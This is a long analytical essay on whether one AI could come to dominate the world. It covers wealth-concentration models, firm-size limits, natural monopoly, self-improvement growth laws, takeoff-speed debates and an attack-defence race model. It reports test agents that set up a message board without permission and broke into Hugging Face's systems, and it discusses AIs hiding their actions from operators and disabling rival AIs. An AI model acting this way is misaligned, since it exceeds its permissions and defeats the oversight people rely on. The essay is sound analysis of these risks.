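A steady transfer from rich to poor is enough to stop the drift in the yard-sale model. Among people, several things act as such a transfer or slow the growth of large fortunes. The most obvious is death. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a tycoon with four children leaves each of them a quarter of the fortune, and if they have four children each, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. An AI need not die, and it can make a thousand copies of itself without dividing anything, as long as the copies all want the same thing. But companies and states don't die of old age either, and none has taken over the world, so mortality can't be the whole explanation. AIs also have something like heirs, because developers replace old models with new ones. An AI would lose its fortune if its successor had other goals.

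Taxation is a deliberate way to redistribute wealth. When Bouchaud and Mézard added an income tax to their model, inequality fell, and it fell further if the state shared out the revenue equally. To their surprise, adding a wealth tax on top of the income tax could increase inequality if the state redistributed too little of the wealth tax revenue. Astral Codex Ten suggests that voters might accept much heavier wealth taxes once the economy no longer depended on capitalists, and that taxes high enough to keep returns on wealth below economic growth would eventually make everyone equal. An AI could be as easy to tax as a person if somebody could find and seize its property. Finding the property might be hard if the owner is a changing group of copies. Seizing it requires police and courts that the AI does not control, so taxes might hardly restrain a dominant AI, though they might restrain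 a merely rich one quite well.

Limited time and attention restrain people because neither grows with wealth. Somebody who owns a hundred companies has the same 24 hours in a day as somebody who owns one, and has to leave most decisions to others. An AI can attend to more things by running more copies of itself. Those copies need hardware and electricity, but money can buy both, so an AI's attention can grow with its wealth.

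People who delegate decisions also risk disloyalty. A manager may pursue a career at the owner's expense, and a provincial governor may rebel. Copies of one model begin with the same weights, which should make disloyalty less likely, but an AI may also employ other models, or copies that have changed. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs that run companies to audit and monitor their subordinates and to test the goals of new ones, because a disloyal subordinate with enough authority could take the company's assets. Human owners do much the same work, though AIs might do it more cheaply.

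Some present-day agents disobey the people in charge of them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, during tests of AI agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up a message board without permission, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were disloyal to their testers but cooperated with each other on a large scale. An AI in charge of such agents might have as much trouble controlling them as the human testers did, or it might be conspiring with them.

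### Why there is no single giant firm

Organisations also become harder to coordinate as they grow. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why, if firms are so useful, one big firm doesn't produce everything. Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind give three reasons why human firms stop growing. People can attend to only so much. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so details get lost whenever work passes from one person to another. And employees have their own careers to think about.

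Imas and colleagues built an economic model in which dividing the work raises output per worker quickly at first, while the strain on attention eventually lowers it. In their worked example, output per worker is highest at this size:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Here c measures how well the workers coordinate. Human specialists have a c of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of six workers. Raising c to 0.9 gives about 17 workers, and 0.99 gives 174. Once c reaches 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Better skills at tasks such as coding or writing raise output but don't change the best size. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model AIs could become far better than people at every individual task and still work best in small firms. If c were already close to 1, though, a small improvement in coordination might let a single firm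 take over a large market.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks AI organisations would escape most of these internal problems. He compares them with empires in strategy games such as Civilization, where a bigger empire gets more land, people and science, which make it bigger still, so designers add artificial penalties for expansion. Real empires slowed down partly because officials and aristocrats pursued their own interests, which the games can't simulate. Millidge hopes AIs within an organisation would not betray each other like this. They could also send each other the internal states of their networks at terabytes per second, whereas people exchange roughly one ambiguous word per second. An AI organisation might therefore keep growing exponentially far beyond the size at which human ones slow down. He still thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely in a close race, partly because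 he expects rivals to unite against the leader.

One reply is that somebody has to read all those messages. If each of 1,000 copies reads a report from every other copy, they read about a million reports in total. With 2,000 copies they read about four million, so each copy spends twice as long reading. Managers can reduce the reading by summarising, but summaries leave things out whether a person or a machine writes them. Copies also tend to have the same blind spots. In Imas and colleagues' example, human coders write poorly and human writers code poorly, and mixed teams do far better than either group alone. A thousand copies of one model can't cover for each other's weaknesses this way.

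The evidence so far supports the reply. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information in handovers or checked the work badly. In another study, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that agents trained to work together easily end up working separately.

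This is good evidence about current agents but weak evidence about what is possible. Nobody has found a reason why agents could not learn to coordinate much better, and developers have a strong incentive to teach them. Their coordination would not have to be perfect, either. Walmart operates with about two million employees, who make mistakes, misunderstand each other and have their own interests. An AI organisation that coordinated somewhat better could be much larger.

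### Frozen shares and growing shares

If most of these restraints stopped working, power might keep concentrating, or its distribution might stop changing. Paul Christiano has a model of how each share of power could become fixed. Next year's resources come mostly from this year's, so whoever controls resources now can control what they produce. He prefers to ask which values guide the use of resources, since one person may act on several conflicting values. Some values favor spending now and others favor investing. The share guided by values that favor spending shrinks until patient investors hold nearly everything, and then the shares stay the same.

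The first stage can be fast. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on it. One reinvests everything and the other spends half its earnings, so their wealth grows by 10% and 5% a year. After 50 years, the one that reinvests everything has about 91% of their combined wealth.

Christiano admits that this model doesn't fit the world so far. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's. His main explanation is that people are the most important resource, and those who control resources now can't really control the next generation of people. He thinks machine intelligence could change this. Once machines are cheap enough to push human wages below subsistence, value lies in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, and whoever produces these can usually own and control them. Influence might then "crystallise" soon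 after AI reaches human level. He finds this plausible but far from certain.

Astral Codex Ten summarises a related argument from an essay by the blogger No Set Gauge. If AIs do all the work, including founding companies, nobody can improve their position by working. If everyone also has an equally good AI to invest for them, everyone earns the same return, and existing inequality stays as it is. Inequality could become very large in the years just before this, because shares in AI companies might rise enormously, and the winners would then stay rich forever. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the distribution would stay fixed, because taxes and divided inheritances could change it, and so could differences in how much people save. If everybody got a basic income of $50,000 and money grew a thousandfold in a year, somebody who invested half of one year's income would have $25 million the next year,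 while friends who spent it all would still be living on $50,000.

A fixed distribution of power is depressing for people who dislike inequality, but fairly reassuring about the risk of a dominant AI. If three AIs have 50%, 30% and 20% of all power and all grow at 10% a year, they still have those shares after a century, and none becomes dominant that wasn't already. If the largest grows at 12% while the other two grow at 10%, it has about 71% after 50 years and passes 80% after about 77. The starting shares determine the outcome when growth rates are equal. When the rates differ, the starting shares matter less and less, and we would learn little about the final distribution from a comparison with today's human shares.

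Equal returns are a strong assumption. They would have to be equal every year, because AIs with the same average returns but different luck would grow unequal, like the fortunes in the country without a floor. Rich and poor would also have to earn the same returns. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the economist Thomas Piketty compared the endowments of American universities between 1980 and 2010. Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10.2% a year after inflation, while endowments below $100 million earned about 6.2%. Over 30 years, that difference alone roughly triples the size of the large endowments relative to the small ones. Piketty attributed the gap mainly to better investment advice, which large endowments can more easily afford. If everyone had the same AI adviser, the advantage might disappear, as No Set Gauge expects. It would more likely grow if the best AI stayed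 expensive or its owner kept it private.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Whether many parties will have equally good AIs depends partly on whether the AI industry is a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are a standard example, because a second track beside the first costs a lot and adds little. AI looks similar at first, since training a leading model is very expensive but using it to answer one more question is cheap.

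Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. After 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, they revised the paper as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). They described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models, but still expected strong pressure towards concentration. Spending on computing power for the leading models had roughly tripled every year, and only a few companies can sustain that growth. One model can also edit text, check code and give health advice, so its maker can spread the cost over many industries.

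Learning from use could add to the pressure toward concentration. If a popular model improves because its maker learns from its users, it attracts more users and improves further. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this feedback and finds that a market with several competing firms becomes a monopoly once the feedback is strong enough.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both arguments. They think users' data no longer matters much, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on hard problems in virtual environments. They also think fixed costs are not very large relative to the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, but OpenAI probably spent around $5 billion on answering users' questions and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Customers also have different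 tastes. Some prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and the other for mathematics, and may pay for both.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that competitors can imitate a leading model for much less than it cost to build. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained a better model for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's does too. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, and add that a model needs far more computing power to become moderately better, so a much cheaper one can be nearly as good. Users also pay less, with GPT-5 costing an eighth as much per unit of input as OpenAI's best model had about eight months before.

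Goldstein and Salib overstate their case a little when they call it cheap to match the best model six months later. Their argument is much stronger over two or three years. If costs halve every eight months, a model that cost $100 million would still cost about $59 million after six months, and the cost would take nearly three years to fall to $5 million. DeepSeek must have saved money in other ways too, and later imitators may or may not be able to do the same.

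Market shares have moved in their direction. Korinek and Vipra use an estimate that ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and that Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Google DeepMind had 7%, and the estimate did not list Anthropic separately. Revenue gives a rough idea of the position in 2026. Goldstein and Salib cite a March report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $25 billion and that Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). If these reports are right, the two companies have about the same revenue. This comparison does not give full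 market shares, because it leaves out Google and every other company, and the two figures are two months apart.

Market shares are also an imperfect guide to who has power over customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, reports the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a firm may have a large share because it is efficient, and that shares depend on how the market is defined. Goldstein and Salib say that the market for chips is much more concentrated than the market for models, though AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with Nvidia. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. If one party controlled the supply of chips, it could decide which AIs could run, however many companies could design them.

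Even fierce competition among developers would not make them weak. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which the world economy is about six times its present size and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue. Competition keeps their profits down to about 1% of revenue, so customers get most of the benefits, but Goldstein and Salib still call the companies immensely powerful. Each company's revenue would equal only about 1.5% of world output, but having a better AI than the others for even six months might still matter a great deal.

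## Can the leading AI pull away from the rest?

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much AI improves in six months. An AI that is good at AI research could use the time to build a better version of itself, which could then build a better one still. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives the usual argument that this process, recursive self-improvement, might end in a singleton. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it gets better at increasing its intelligence, so its advantage over its rivals compounds. The rivals might not notice at first, because the process may need little from outside the project.

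If this is right, Barnett's comparison with human wealth misses an important difference, because people can't use their money to make themselves ten times more intelligent. But the rivals' AIs may improve themselves too, in which case it is not obvious that a small advantage would grow.

### What happens to a small advantage

Suppose the leading AI has a capability of 1 and the follower has 0.9. Each improves itself, and neither learns anything from the other. If x is an AI's capability, dx/dt is the speed at which it increases. Here are three simple growth laws:

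- Diminishing returns (dx/dt = √x): an AI that is four times as capable improves twice as fast.
- Exponential growth (dx/dt = x): an AI that is four times as capable improves four times as fast.
- Accelerating growth (dx/dt = x²): an AI that is four times as capable improves sixteen times as fast.

This is how capable the follower is at the moment when the leader reaches 10, 100 and 1,000:

| Growth law | Leader at 10 | Leader at 100 | Leader at 1,000 |
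|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 9.7 | 99 | 997 |
| Exponential | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| Accelerating | 4.7 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

If a follower starts with 90% of the leader's capability and both grow exponentially, the follower stays at 90%. With diminishing returns, it nearly catches up, and the ratio between the two tends to 1. The leader pulls away only if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if the leader's capability starts at 1 and equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, it grows without bound as t approaches 1, while the follower's reaches only 9.

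No AI can become infinitely capable, so accelerating growth has to stop somewhere, perhaps because the AI runs out of hardware or of things to discover. The leader's advantage depends heavily on where it stops. The leader is about twice as capable as the follower if it reaches a capability of 10, and more than 100 times as capable if it reaches 1,000.

The follower's delay, however, stays the same under all three laws. If t is in years, the follower always reaches each level about 40 days after the leader. Under accelerating growth, the follower's capability shoots up too, 40 days later. So self-improvement changes how much can happen during the leader's 40-day lead but does not make that lead longer, and the leader has to use its advantage before the 40 days are over.

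Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people who disagree about self-improvement should write down the curve they expect for "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. They could then say which curves the historical record rules out.

World output has shown something like accelerating growth. Under dx/dt = x², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times for world output, using economist Brad DeLong's rough estimates. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, the next took 600, the one that ended in 1860 took 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still. Accelerating growth can apparently last for centuries and then stop.

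### What four months are worth

When capability doubles at regular intervals, it is easy to convert a lead in time into an advantage in capability:

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 16 times | more than 100,000 times |
| One year | 8 times | about 4,000 times | more than a quadrillion times |

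The numbers depend on what we count as a doubling. An AI that can finish tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at running a company or winning a war. But depending on the doubling time, a four-month lead could be a mild commercial advantage or put the leader too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Millidge argues that for a single AI to dominate, its capability has to double in much less time than its rivals need to reach its current level. If the two times are equal, the leader is only one doubling ahead, and several rivals together could probably match it.

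He doubts that the leading AI could pull away. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a four-month lead leaves room for one new generation at most. Older scenarios had AIs doubling their capability within hours or even seconds, because people assumed an AI would think at a computer's clock speed, billions of steps per second. Present models produce at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) per second, and larger ones are slower. An AI that needed more chips or power stations would also have to wait months or years for people to build them.

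This kind of waiting can cancel most of the benefit of faster thought. Suppose researchers spend ten weeks on a project, nine of them thinking and programming and one waiting for an experiment to run. An AI that thinks and programs 100 times faster would finish in a little over a week, about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast, unless the AI also found a way to learn as much from shorter experiments. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that the parts of an economy that are hard to speed up come to dominate its costs.

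Millidge also suspects that self-improvement has diminishing returns. Developers have to keep doubling the resources for training to get the same small reduction in a model's errors. Better algorithms have brought a fairly steady percentage gain each year, but the field has also grown rapidly, so those gains may have needed more and more effort. His counterexample is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which as far as he knows did not need exponentially growing investment throughout. This counterexample is weaker than he thinks. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

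Some of these delays can be avoided. An AI might learn new skills while running, as people do, instead of waiting for its developers to train a successor. Developers can also improve the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, without retraining it. Nobody knows how far these improvements could go, and Millidge says he leans only weakly against the idea that self-improvement will be very fast.

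### The case for a sudden jump

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about how abruptly AI would go from roughly human-level to far more powerful, a move both sides usually call a "takeoff". Christiano has since become the best-known defender of the gradual view. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would still be faster than anything in economic history. Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt jump. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

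Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the arguments at length online. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and so release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to almost nothing after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, there will be about 22 million. The two piles could be nearly identical in design. Similarly, self-improvement dies out if each improvement helps an AI find slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and grows if the number is slightly more than one. An AI just below this threshold might reveal little about what the next version could do.

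His other main example is our own species. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection for skills like chipping stone axes and outwitting other apes made a fairly small change to an ape's brain, and the resulting brain could also build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that AI developers could also get a very large increase in generality from a small change.

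Yudkowsky doesn't expect much warning from the economy. Rules and bureaucracy slow the use of new technology, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly change when anybody gets the vaccine. Weaker AIs might also have reasons to avoid attention. An AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do better to wait, whereas one that could hide everything might act. He thinks world output could keep growing at about its usual rate until an AI killed everybody.

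Christiano answers that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection did not favor skill at it. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they will build a fairly useful general AI as soon as they can and then improve it. He argues similarly that if some AI could improve itself fast enough to take off in a day, an earlier one, perhaps years before, could have taken off in a month, and it would have taken off first.

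Yudkowsky replies that "earlier" might mean an hour earlier. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction did exist before one that could, but it was the same pile shortly before its builders finished it. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers a gradual takeoff merely from the existence of precursors. The disagreement is about how far ahead of the first very powerful AI its weaker precursors will arrive, and whether rivals can do much with them in the meantime.

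Christiano has asked for historical cases of discoveries that could produce a jump. One candidate is a new algorithm that changes how fast the computation needed for a problem grows with its size. Sorting a million items by comparing every item with every other takes about a trillion comparisons, but a good sorting method takes about 20 million. If AI research were stuck on a problem like that, solving it could have a huge effect. Christiano did not know of a case that had come suddenly and had much economic impact, and he said his view would change a lot if such cases were common.

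Even a sudden jump in ability might not leave one AI in charge, since our ancestors pulled ahead of the other apes as a species rather than as one individual. For one AI to dominate, a single project has to cross the threshold for that jump well before the next one does. A sudden threshold makes this easier, because the other developers would have no slightly weaker version to study or copy. But developers who were only days behind might cross it within days too.

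### Would rivals be close behind?

Christiano expects close rivals mainly because of how much will have been invested in AI. He thinks big jumps happen when a neglected technology first attracts serious investment. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the game of Go, came when a large laboratory took on a problem that small teams and individual programmers had been working on. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in it and to have already found the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total investment jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because many easy improvements might then be left at the end.

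Christiano himself expects rapid change near the end of the takeoff. AI might make the whole field's research twice as fast, then double its speed again after six months, and again after three. This is accelerating growth, the only law in the table that lets a leader pull away. So people who accept Christiano's view can't rule out a dominant AI just by saying that progress will be gradual. They also need the lead to be small by the time the doubling times become short.

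A lead can last despite competition. In the same exchange, Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lose its lead in AI chips and that rivals such as Google would push down its high prices. But in early 2024 Nvidia still had nearly the whole market for data-centre graphics processors, even though the money at stake had grown enormously.

Hanson relies more on the general history of innovation. AI Impacts reports his view that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one, and that citations of academic papers show the same pattern in every field. If AI is similar, a project with one brilliant idea will still depend on thousands of small improvements by other people. Yudkowsky thinks events have gone against Hanson, and points to AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. These examples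 show that a single laboratory can surprise its field, but they are weaker evidence that it can stay ahead. Several companies have since built better language models than GPT-3.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that people often compare an AI with an individual when they should compare it with a society. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of knowledge that other people have accumulated. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace therefore expects an AI somewhat cleverer than a human to sell its work, as people do, rather than build up a private stock of technology better than everyone else's, so its discoveries would mostly end up with the rest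 of society.

This is a good argument about one AI of roughly human ability. It is less convincing when a company can run 100,000 copies, which together could do the work of a Manhattan Project. Grace also makes an exception for problems that depend on the best mind available, where adding more people doesn't help. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9, the first AI to solve a level 10 problem has overtaken all of humanity at that task, even though it is only slightly better than the best human. This exception matters for AI research, though it is hard to say how much of that research depends on the best mind.

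### Can a gradual takeoff have one winner?

In a 2019 essay on soft takeoff published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the gradual view for the sake of argument. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He began with Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, partly because weapons went out of date so quickly. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it is 100 times faster, less than four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

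Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that, contrary to a common objection, the leading project would not have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas that anyone can use, and the leading project has another 100 secret ideas while the second project has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and its rival 1,050, even if the rest of the world discovers far more each year than either of them. If projects make progress in proportion to the ideas they can use, the leader also adds to its secrets slightly faster than its rival.

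Secrets leak, as they did when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite the country's efforts to keep it there. But Kokotajlo thought an AI company would leak less than a national economy, and that spying would not speed up 10 or 100 times along with research. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If its investors were patient, the leader also would not have to reveal its ideas by selling products. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

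Some months later he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that one step of his argument was wrong. He had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The growth laws above give the same result, with a time gap that stays at 40 days.

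Public research hurts the leader because, although it speeds up both projects, it lets the follower reach the leader's current position sooner. Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, which gives the leader a three-year lead. If public research then raises the follower's rate to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. The leader would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead to keep its three-year lead. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument had failed and that leads have a strong automatic tendency to shrink when progress speeds up across many projects.

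Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A leading company can also attract more investors and better staff, and it can lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he thought it much less plausible that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of larger ones, so a company might not need to fight a state to use its power.

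The correction seems right, and it makes the share of research that stays private very important. As progress accelerates, a lead shrinks if most progress is public and stays the same if none is. The leader would still need some other advantage to lengthen its lead, but secrecy could preserve the lead until the doubling time was short enough for a few months to be decisive.

### The race in 2026

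The public evidence so far shows a close race. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of models' capabilities. The lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI put the best open models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best models overall. If one company had been pulling away, we would expect its models to have stayed on top for longer and longer.

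A four-month gap is tolerable at the current rate of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures capability by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months on one version of the measure. At that rate, an AI four months behind could complete tasks about half as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to a week, the same lag would leave it hopelessly behind, so we can't infer much about the future from the lag alone.

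Hardware is more concentrated than capability. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. If AIs can rapidly improve themselves but need huge amounts of computing power and energy to do it, Segal expects the gap between the leading countries and the followers to widen, perhaps permanently. The growth laws above assumed that both AIs had the same resources. If more hardware let the leader double its capability every four months while the follower took five, the ratio between their capabilities would double in 20 months, even under plain exponential growth. But several competing companies share the American computing power, so the figures are stronger evidence for a dominant country than for a dominant AI.

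AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures are not independent. The company did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is not very surprising, because doubling the pace by saving time would require AI to remove half of the time the work takes. If AI instantly did a task that took up 26% of researchers' time, the other 74% would take as long as before, and the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

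Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, this means each improvement still leads to less than one further improvement unless people keep adding money, hardware and human work. This is some evidence against a takeoff already under way, but much weaker evidence about when one might start, because the process would look like it needed outside help whether each improvement led to 0.9 or 0.99 further improvements.

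An index of this kind also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company with an unreleased model six months ahead of its public one could look level with its competitors. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point in a takeoff and keep their innovations to themselves. If he is right, public rankings will be least reliable during a takeoff, when people most need them. Inspectors with access to the companies' internal models could see more than the rankings show.

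A change in the growth law could be hard to detect, even from the inside. In the example of accelerating growth, the leader starts out 1.11 times as capable as the follower. Half a year later, halfway to its runaway growth, it is still only 1.22 times as capable, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise in the tests. It becomes twice as capable as the follower only about 40 days before the runaway growth.

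## Could the strongest AI defeat all the others?

A leading AI can take control only if it disables its rivals before they can protect themselves or unite against it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between attack and defence in *The polarity problem*, the draft paper which argues that several superintelligences would be safer than one. They posted the draft online for comments and seem never to have published a revised version, so we should treat the model as a first attempt.

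### Attack time, defence time and lag

In the basic model, two AIs each go through a takeoff. It ends when the AI is pursuing goals of its own and has become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The second AI starts its takeoff later than the first, and this delay is the lag. Attack time is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to disable an undefended rival for good. Defence time is how long it needs after its takeoff to make itself safe. The first AI prevails if

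attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose takeoff takes 100 days, the lag is 20 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare. The first AI can attack on day 130. If defence takes 15 days, the second AI won't be safe until day 135, five days too late. If defence takes only 5 days, the second AI is safe on day 125 and both survive. Defence has to be quicker than attack by more than the lag.

The length of the takeoff matters only if one AI gets through it faster than the other. If both take 10 days, or both take 1,000, a 15-day defence would still come five days too late. But if the first AI took 100 days and the second took only 90, perhaps because it could imitate the first, the defence would be ready in time.

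Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of the takeoff matters. He imagined a project with a six-month lead, whose AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leader's AI is therefore superintelligent three months before its rival's begins that last stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that the rival is still exactly six months behind, and in their model only time counts. They accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if success depended on the two sides' relative capability. Bostrom seems to be right, since a far more capable attacker could probably break a defence that would have stopped an equal.

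Nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each a normal distribution and calculate the chance that the first AI prevails. They work through two cases. The numbers below could be in days, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | nearly 1 |
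| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

With the short lag, lag and defence time add up to 18 days on average, 12 fewer than the attack takes. The standard deviation of the difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the first AI would succeed only if the difference shifted from its average by nearly three standard deviations in that AI's favour.

Both answers are close to certainty partly because the assumed uncertainty about the attack time is so small. If the standard deviation were 10 days instead of 3, the first AI's chance in the second row would be about 13%, roughly forty times as high. Probably no one could estimate the length of an unprecedented attack to within three days.

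A cruder method works without probability distributions. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the first AI will prevail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. That person might be 92% confident that the attack time is not the longest of the three, which gives the first AI at least a 92% chance of prevailing. If the lag were four months, like the gap in 2026 between the best models and the best open ones, the second AI could not stop an attack that took less than four months to prepare, whatever its defence.

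The basic model also assumes that there are only two AIs, that each knows whether it is ahead, and that the leader always attacks while the follower always defends. In the model, an attack on an undefended rival never fails, a finished defence holds forever, and the AIs meet once and do not bargain. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Permanent defence is among the least plausible, because a software update could make a safe system vulnerable.

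### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are thinking mainly of cyberattacks. They draw on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that the offence-defence balance, or how hard attacking is compared with defending, can depend on how much both sides invest.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker needs to find just one that the defender has not fixed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If each side finds half the flaws, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. If each finds 99% of them, the attacker's chance is back to 63%, and at 99.9% it falls below 10%. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, and the defender only once the search is nearly complete.

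AI might make such a thorough search practical, but attackers and defenders can both use AI, and new software brings new flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attack will be quicker than defence. Millidge thinks that defence generally has the advantage in cybersecurity, especially when defenders have their own AI security engineers. He still suspects that an AI which had finished improving itself would be very good at breaking in, and he regards sabotaging a competitor's computers as the most obvious way to win quickly. Gaining political power or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long if the leader were a few months ahead.

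In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that rivals usually need less time to counter a breakthrough than its owner needs to dominate everyone with it. For example, scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until 1945. Wu also points out that an AI can't disable competitors it does not know about. These are good reasons to expect an attack to take a long time, but they don't settle whether rivals could counter it, because rivals that lag behind the leader must prepare faster than it does by more than that lag.

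### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still prefer to leave its rivals alone. In a fuller version of the model, it attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking, which means that

chance of success > (value of not attacking − value of failure) ÷ (value of victory − value of failure)

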